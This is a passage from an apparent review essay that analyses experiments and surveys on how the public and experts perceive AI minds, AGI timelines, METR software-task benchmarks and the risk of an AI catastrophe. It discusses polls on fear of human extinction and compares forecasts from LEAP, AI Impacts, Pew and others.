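None of these surveys shows whether learning how language models work changes what people think of them. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults through Prolific who had no background in computer science and said they knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos about large language models or no video.

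All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and a similar structure, including a passage on how models learn from large amounts of text. They differed in how they presented the models:

- In the machine video, the narrator explained next-word prediction. He took the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and described how a model weighs the clues in it before picking a likely word, such as "beach".
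- In the tool video, he described what people use the models for and gave tips on writing requests.
- In the companion video, he called the models "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who truly cares.

Participants then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, such as doing computations, having intentions and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers sorted the 40 items into cognitive, emotional and physiological capacities using factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike.

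Only the companion video changed these ratings. People who watched it gave an average rating of 2.76 across all 40 capacities, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference is about four-tenths of a standard deviation, judging by the width of the published confidence intervals, so it is noticeable but not large. It was about half a point for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), and close to zero for physiological ones such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video mentioned, so participants weren't merely repeating what they had heard.

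The machine video didn't make people think language models have less of a mind. This result is not very informative for feelings and bodily sensations, because people who hadn't watched the companion video already rated these near the bottom of the scale, so the ratings had little room to fall. But they rated cognitive capacities above the midpoint, and learning about next-word prediction didn't noticeably lower those ratings either. People could apparently believe both that a model picks one likely word after another and that it can know or remember things.

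There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers planned group sizes that would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The machine video also explained the mechanism without the dismissive conclusion that people often attach to it. The narrator said that models "simply predict what word comes next", but he also called one stage of the process "context understanding" and ended by saying that the technology is transforming society. A video arguing that models understand nothing might have had more effect.

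The machine video did change some other attitudes. On seven-point scales, people who watched it were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get language models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), and they felt more positive about the models overall (4.98 against 4.48). It didn't reliably change how much they trusted the models' answers. The only clear difference in trust was between the tool video (4.77) and the companion video (4.31), which presented a chatbot as a caring friend and made it seem more human. Trust among people who saw the machine video or no video fell between those two scores.

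### From beliefs to behaviour

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 new participants to test whether the videos affect how people use a model's answers. After watching a video, if they were shown one, each participant answered eight difficult two-option factual questions, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. Each question came with a pre-written reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta.

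The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether its explanation contradicted it. In one contradictory reply, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. The researchers counted participants as relying on Theta when their answer matched Theta's.

The videos made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with Theta overall, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups. But people who had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. Their agreement fell 30 points, from 87% when a reply was consistent to 57% when it contradicted itself. Across all participants, agreement fell 23 points, from 85% to 62%.

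Knowing how a model writes may therefore help people notice when its answer doesn't make sense. A false answer with a smooth explanation is more dangerous, but the researchers did not test whether the machine video helped people notice those. Participants overall were poor at spotting wrong answers. They agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

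The second experiment also repeated ten of the questions about mental capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings. But ratings of the five cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while the models had become more capable. The researchers suggest that ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology. Part of the fall may be due to different screening, because the researchers screened the first group by knowledge of AI and the second by how often participants used language models.

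Using Theta had a similar effect on some people. Among participants who had watched the companion video, those who rated the cognitive capacities before answering the factual questions gave an average of 5.83, and those who rated them afterward gave 5.41. The difference was slightly larger in the group that had watched the tool video. Theta contradicted itself in half of its replies, far more often than a real chatbot would, so this is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary chatbot use.

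These experiments measured what people thought immediately after one short video, whereas in daily life people hear many conflicting messages about AI over years, often from sources trying to sell something. Participants in the first experiment were also unusual, since about 94% had at least a bachelor's degree and two-thirds were women.

### Minds, autonomy and perceived danger

Chen and colleagues did not ask participants how dangerous they thought AI was. Their closest question was about overall feelings, and the machine video made people's answers more positive. But a person can feel better about today's chatbots and still worry that a later system will threaten humanity.

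Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) measured perceived harm in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They gave participants different descriptions of Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In their first experiment, with 254 American adults, half read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the other half read that it stayed off until someone turned it on. In the example given to the first group, Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, and stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat.

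Participants then rated statements about AI in general, such as that it may harm future generations, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read about the autonomous Corion rated AI as more harmful by about half a point on average, or 0.28 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

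A second experiment, with 256 new participants, varied whether Corion could feel. In one version it felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and in the other it felt nothing. The sentient version raised perceived harm by a similar amount, with an effect size of 0.32. Across all four experiments, with 2,702 participants in total, autonomy raised perceived threat more than sentience did, and the effect of sentience was inconsistent.

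Autonomy and sentience are hard to separate completely as causes, because people infer one from the other. Participants who read only that Corion was autonomous also thought it more sentient, and those who read only that it was sentient thought it far more autonomous. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public whether AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed. Some of the 59% may have been imagining an AI that also has desires and acts on its own.

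The descriptions raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 and ratings of its sentience from 6 to 69, but they changed perceived harm from AI by only about half a point out of 7. If that pattern holds for real systems, persuading people that chatbots have no mind would do little to reduce their fear of AI. However, Pauketat and colleagues described a fictional assistant and didn't explain how language models work, so neither set of experiments tested how that explanation affects fear.

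## When the public and experts expect human-level AI

A person who thinks little of today's AI could still fear a catastrophe if they expected much more powerful AI to arrive soon. Surveys have given conflicting results on whether the public expects this. In 2018, Americans put the chance of human-level AI arriving within ten years at better than even, and in 2023 their typical guess was five years. But in 2024 most Swedes said AI would never do every job as well as people. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers defined the AI differently and gave people different ways to answer.

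### Two American surveys and a Swedish one

In 2018 the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The *High-level machine intelligence* chapter of their GovAI report defines the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each one. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

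Zhang and Dafoe then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which put the chance at 50% by 2026. AI researchers' answers to a similar survey in 2016 put it at 50% by 2061. The researchers were forecasting a harder target, machines that beat all humans at all tasks, so the two dates are not strictly comparable. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the difference in definitions could explain such a large gap, citing a 2017 pilot study in which the public gave fairly similar forecasts. But the pilot asked about computers with the intelligence of an average person, which is no harder a target than the one in the main survey, so it can't rule out the definition as a cause.

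The 54% for 2028 also needs some caution, because people who have no idea how likely something is often call it fifty-fifty, though this wouldn't explain the much higher figures for later years. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering answered the same questions as everyone else, so the definition doesn't explain why their forecasts were somewhat lower, with medians of 50% for 2028 and 73% for 2068. In 2018, technical knowledge seems to have been associated with longer timelines.

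The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asked for a number of years instead of a probability. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median guess in 2023 was that AI would be sentient in five years. Of the respondents, 20% said AI was already sentient and 10% said it never would be. In a supplementary survey that year, the median was five years for human-level AI, five for superintelligence and only two for artificial general intelligence (AGI). These three medians exclude everyone who said "never".

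AGI usually means roughly the same thing as human-level AI, so it makes little sense for one to arrive three years before the other. It is also odd for superintelligence, which is far more capable than people, to arrive at the same time as human-level AI. The survey didn't define any of these terms, and many respondents were probably guessing what an unfamiliar phrase meant.

They may not have had much of an opinion about sentience either. The question that produced the five-year median began "If you had to guess", and 90% of people either gave a number or said that AI was already sentient. But when the same survey asked whether AI could ever be sentient and let people say they weren't sure, only 38% said yes, while 38% weren't sure and 24% said no. Many of the people who answered the first question therefore didn't firmly expect sentient AI to arrive at all.

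The Swedish survey had a better sample. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited 4,046 adults chosen at random from the Swedish population, and 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. The researchers first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. People who said yes then chose one of six periods for when this would happen, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

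About 72% of the Swedes surveyed said human-level AI would never happen. About 13% expected it within ten years, based on adding up the published table (the paper's text gives 12%), and another 15% expected it later. A quarter of the people invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in the subject, but it would have to be extremely skewed for most Swedes to expect human-level AI by 2034.

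### How "never" and the definition change a median

Suppose a researcher asks nine people when they expect human-level AI. Five answer 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years, and four answer "never". If the researcher leaves out the "never" answers, the median is 10 years. If the researcher counts them as later than any date, the median is 40 years.

Now suppose the person who said 40 years becomes more sceptical and switches to "never". The median for the whole group becomes "never", because five of the nine now say so. But the median among those who still give a date falls from 10 years to 7.5. A researcher who leaves out the "never" answers would therefore report that the group now expects AI sooner, although it has become more doubtful.

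The median Swede expected no human-level AI at all, but the median among the 28% who did expect it was 11 to 15 years. Reporting only the second figure could make it seem that Swedes expect human-level AI fairly soon. The paper's abstract gives the believers' expectation as more than 20 years, which contradicts its own table, where only about a fifth of them chose that answer.

Leaving out "never" matters much less for the AIMS question on sentience, because only 10% gave that answer. However, the number of people who say "never" depends partly on how easy the question makes it. The Swedish survey first asked whether the development would happen, so a sceptic could just say no, whereas AIMS asked people to guess a number of years and offered "never" as an exception.

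The definition of human-level AI can matter even more, including for experts. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. As Fors Connolly and colleagues note, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116.

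The 69-year gap between these dates is hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of jobs they can't easily imagine a machine doing, such as nursing or the priesthood. The Swedish question about "all types of jobs" is close to the version that produced the later date, so its wording may well have increased the number of people who answered "never".

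These surveys don't establish that the public has short timelines. Americans gave early dates when researchers asked for a number, but many would not have said unprompted that the technology was coming. The YouGov survey of April 2026 also suggests modest expectations, since Americans predicted that AI would be only slightly better at most tasks in ten years.

### The same questions for experts and the public

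The best comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts and the public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the panel in 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, people who work in the industry, policy researchers and economists. At its start, the panel also included 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

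Most people in the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the American population on known traits, but these people have probably thought harder about forecasting than the average adult.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In one question, respondents estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Other questions were about AI's effects on society. The table gives medians for the first two rows, averages for the third and shares of each group for the rest.

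| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI does with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Level of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
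| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The public expected the eight-hour milestone seven years later than the experts and nine years later than the superforecasters. In the 2018 comparison, the public instead expected human-level AI decades before the researchers did. The questions differ, so we can't subtract one gap from the other, but experts have brought their forecasts forward. AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at all tasks by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

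All three groups made similar forecasts for the end of 2026, but their longer-run forecasts differed. At the start of the survey, the longest tasks that any model could do with 80% success took people about 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for December was 3 hours, which meant doubling in about eight months. But the public didn't expect models to reach 8 hours until 2037, which would require progress to slow until each doubling took about seven years. Few people probably had such a sudden slowdown in mind. More likely, they answered the question about 2026 by adding something to the latest figure, and the question about eight-hour tasks from a general sense that AI that capable is a long way off.

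The impact question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each person divided 100% between the levels. On average, experts assigned 35% to AI being at level 8 by 2040, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to about a one in three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then.

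The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025. AI progressed rapidly in between, but the public's expectations hardly changed. Among people who answered both times, the public's average rose by only 0.07 levels, from 7.18 to 7.25, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

### Human-level AI in the panel's forecasts

The panel also forecast AGI, under a demanding definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a human worker, and be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Zhang and Dafoe's definition was less demanding, requiring machines only to beat the median human.

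The institute highlights an expert median of 2050, but experts gave that date assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, so the probability of AGI by then is about 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it passes 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. Leaving out "not this century" makes the median earlier, as leaving out "never" does in the nine-person example.

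Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047. The institute's highlighted AGI figures cover only these two groups, so the software question remains the most direct comparison with the public.

The AGI question asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, so people had to predict the opinions of other forecasters as well as the technology. If experts are slow to agree that a system meets the definition, the forecast date will be later than the AI's arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with this kind of question in its first survey, which asked people what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. After readers of its post *Introducing LEAP* objected, it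 revised both the post and the full report.

Expert forecasts also depend heavily on who the experts are. In February 2026, before a small summit for people who work on catastrophic risks, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety estimated when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

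That is more than 20 years before LEAP's experts reach even odds, even though the safety leaders' definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it includes physical jobs. Several of the leaders said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. People tend to go into AI safety because they think powerful AI is coming soon, so we should expect early dates from them whether or not they are right.

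### How the software forecasts have held up

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs the benchmark behind the eight-hour question. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first do most of the tasks, to establish how long each takes a person. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work without help. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

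On 8 May 2026, before the LEAP survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. That was slightly above what the median member of the public expected by the end of the year, and close to what the experts and superforecasters expected.

METR's latest update appeared on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

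This probably refers to 50% success, the level that METR usually emphasises, so it doesn't directly tell us whether a model has reached eight hours at 80%. We can make two rough estimates:

- If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since it stood at 3.1 hours in May, it was nearly 11 hours by 20 November.
- In the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. If the same ratio holds for a 40-hour week, the 80% horizon is now about 5 hours.

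Even on the lower estimate, three more months of progress at the recent pace would take it past eight hours, so the milestone has either already arrived or is very close. The experts' forecast of 2030 now looks too late, the superforecasters' 2028 probably does too, and the public's 2037 looks about a decade too late.

Specialists who follow these measurements have made the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one working week. In early March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

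The measurements are uncertain. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long, and in May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon is also a slightly misleading scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens some long-run trend lines, but it matters less for the progress of 2026, most of which was above 30 minutes.

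A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can check the result. METR also compares AI with people who are new to a project, not with employees who know it well. It warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference using figures from OpenAI and Google about AI's performance on their own research. At 80% success, estimates that extend METR's scale to newer models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. At the OpenAI ratio, a model that could do eight-hour tasks on the benchmark would manage only about 15 minutes of OpenAI's research work. The estimates are extrapolated from other test scores, so the exact ratios may be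 off, but the gap is large enough to matter.

The public's forecast for this particular benchmark was much too slow, but that does not simply prove the public wrong about AI. The question was about eight-hour software tasks, and someone without a technical background may well have taken it to mean replacing a programmer for a day, which is further off.

### Whether the public expects more harm

The evidence supports, for some kinds of harm but not others, the popular account that ordinary people underestimate what AI can do and yet expect more damage from it than experts do. For those other kinds, the evidence contradicts the account. If the public expects AI to be less capable than experts do, we might instead predict that it also expects less harm.

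Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035.

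The public expected less harm than the experts did when the question was about a concrete disaster with a threshold and a deadline, as we would predict from the public's lower expectations of AI's abilities. But that disaster is far smaller than human extinction, and a person could think it unlikely and still be very worried about the worst case.

The public is more pessimistic than experts about how AI will change ordinary life. In the earlier LEAP survey, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. While 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, only 37% of the public did, and 39% expected it to make people worse at them. The two groups were about equally pessimistic about AI's effect on relationships.

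Pew Research Center found a similar division when it surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. The experts were also more willing to trust AI with important decisions (51%, compared with 13% of the public). Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025.

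The same research gives little sign that people regard AI as a fad. Only 21% of the public thought others were making too big a deal of AI, while 36% thought they were making too little of it. People can think a technology is important because they expect it to do harm, even if they don't think it is especially clever. For example, workers can lose their jobs to a mediocre program if employers find it cheap enough.

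Pew's experts may be right to worry less about jobs, but they are not neutral. They have chosen to work on AI, many earn a living from it, and they are less likely than most people to expect it to replace them. Some of their lack of concern is what we would expect from any profession asked about its own product.

### Experts' probabilities of catastrophe

GovAI reports that in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of the public, 34% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. A little more than a quarter expected it to be good, and 18% said they didn't know. The AI researchers in the 2016 survey gave an average probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome and 27% to an extremely good one.

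The 12% and the 9% measure different things. If each of 100 people gave a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and each had to pick the outcome they thought most likely, none would pick that one. To compare the two groups, Zhang and Dafoe put all the answers on a scale from −2 for extremely bad to +2 for extremely good. The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08, both close to neutral. In 2018, Americans expected more capable AI sooner than the experts did, and they expected more harm from it.

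Later surveys of AI researchers have also found optimism about the likely outcome alongside worry about the worst case. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents had published at leading conferences, which shows that they understand how to build AI but not that they can forecast its effects. Researchers with strong feelings about the future may also have been more willing to answer.

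LEAP used a narrower definition, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts under different assumptions. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
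|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, so AI would be the largest part of the danger. Forecasters who expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to improve safeguards in time gave lower figures than those who did not.

In these forecasts, rapid progress in AI capability makes a catastrophe this century five times as likely. They also show that an expert can think a catastrophe unlikely and still regard it as one of the century's greatest risks, since a 10% chance that more than 800 million people will die is alarming by any ordinary standard.

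The AI safety leaders gave much higher figures. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. This outcome is broader in one way than LEAP's because it includes people losing control over their future without dying. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. The question also wasn't limited to outcomes caused by AI.

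Selection probably explains more of the difference than the definition does. Someone who thought the risk was 1% would be less likely to devote a career to it or be invited to a meeting about it. The 25% figure is a fair account of what these 59 people believe, but not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

Their answers are more useful for seeing whether short timelines go with greater fear. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Although they think about both questions for a living, they disagreed about the danger mostly for other reasons.

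The Swedish survey suggests that expectations of AI's power and its danger can diverge even further among the public. While 28% of respondents thought AI would ever do all jobs as well as people, 41% thought it would cause a very large rise in unemployment, 39% a very large deterioration of democracy, and 34% superintelligent machines beyond human control. At least 5% of respondents must have expected uncontrollable superintelligence but not AI that could do every job. These views don't necessarily contradict each other, since a machine could outwit governments without matching people at physical jobs such as hairdressing. But in a survey about jobs, some people who expect humans to lose control of AI would appear to doubt that it will ever match human abilities.

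## How many people fear or expect an AI catastrophe

Published figures for the share of Americans who fear or expect an AI catastrophe range from 4% to 73%. Opinion has changed somewhat since 2023, when the lowest figure appeared, but most of the spread comes from differences in what pollsters ask. Some ask whether people are concerned about a catastrophe, others whether there is a risk of one or whether it is likely, and very few ask whether it is likely by a given date. Someone who sees a 5% chance of an AI disaster could truthfully say both that they are very concerned about it and that it is unlikely.

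### Concern about human survival

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reached 1,316 adults in May 2026 by calling random telephone numbers, Quinnipiac's usual method. The margin of error was 3.4 points, and chance would rarely move a result of 73% by more than about 3 points. Bias from people who don't answer the phone could move it further, but probably not enough to turn this majority into a minority.

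The question is easy to say yes to because "could" and "potentially" limit it to a possibility, and something can threaten human survival without ending it. YouGov regularly asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Even liberals were less likely to express concern in YouGov's survey than adults overall were in Quinnipiac's.

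CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry is closer to the fear that AI will escape human control, but it can include harms much smaller than a catastrophe. A program that emptied a few bank accounts without being told to would arguably count.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people might use it to report how likely an outcome seems, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, so anyone reporting how bad it would be should say "very concerned" even if they think the chance is tiny.

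### The 63% figure, and other polls about likelihood

In a Politico poll released on 16 September 2026, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The London polling company Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for the poll between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), also published on 16 September, gives the same total in its headline.

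Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave another answer or didn't know. Both headlines go beyond the result, because the question was about the size of a risk, not fear. A patient might call a 5% chance of dying in an operation a moderate or even significant risk and still expect to survive.

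The 17% are harder to interpret. If they meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, about one adult in six expects this to happen. But some may have meant only that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity, which is a claim about its abilities.

Polls that ask whether a catastrophe is likely come closer to measuring expectation, but their results differ. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey by the magazine The Argument in which only 27% of 3,008 registered voters, questioned between 29 May and 3 June 2026, said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The difference in wording seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though some respondents may have taken "destroy humanity" to include the ruin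 of civilisation as well as the death of everyone.

YouGov asked a similar question in April 2023, and 44% of the 1,000 adult citizens surveyed from its opt-in panel thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The survey also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. Nuclear weapons came first at 70%, followed by world war at 67% and an act of God at 62%. A global inability to have children got 36% and an alien invasion 25%.

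The figure for aliens is a reason to read the others cautiously, because it is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expected aliens to exterminate them in 2023. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 2% included an alien invasion. Many people who call a dramatic event "somewhat likely" in a survey probably mean little more than that they can imagine it.

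There is less evidence from other countries, and the best is still the random-sample survey in Sweden, where 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. That is a prediction rather than a worry, but losing control of a machine would not necessarily kill people. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, concludes that the American and British publics may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects, though results vary between surveys.

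### How much priority people give it

Voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction rarely treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's survey, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. By subtraction, about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and named AI. They make up roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else who named AI. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but the two groups seem to have given AI nearly the same priority.

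These voters may still care about extinction, despite the "don't care" in the title. A person who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living because it affects them this month, while extinction seems distant or beyond any politician's power. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

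Another possible reason is that people answered "likely" casually. A person who really expected everyone they know to die because of AI would presumably rank it above most other issues, unless they thought the deaths were centuries away.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities measured everyday worry about AI separately from beliefs about extinction. It surveyed 2,444 adults through Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to the American population. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. YouGov had just found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many people, then, express concern when a pollster asks but seldom worry about it day to day. The researchers had no comparable figure for other issues, though, and people may seldom worry about nuclear war day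 to day either.

AI also ranked low when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 4% of adults would choose AI, behind nuclear war (42%), a pandemic (8%), climate change and an asteroid impact. But a person who thought extinction by AI quite likely might still think nuclear war likelier, so more than 4% may take AI seriously as a threat.

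YouGov's August 2025 question partly avoids this problem by allowing three choices. Robots and AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Two months earlier, another YouGov survey had found that 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race. If the two samples held similar views, more than half of the people with that concern would not have chosen AI in August.

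People also worry about AI for reasons other than catastrophe. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making. The organisation asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Superintelligence came 13th, just ahead of low-quality AI content.

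The exact rank of superintelligence is uncertain because items in the middle of the list had similar scores, but misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were clearly ahead of it. Its average score was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Participants were more concerned about autonomous weapons, which ranked sixth, and about handing more and more decisions over to AI, which ranked seventh. Both could end very badly even without AI that is smarter than people.

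People who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about the others. The average correlation between two items was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Answers to a question about extinction therefore probably reflect some of this general unease, along with any specific belief about machines killing people. Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with everyday worry than expecting extinction was.

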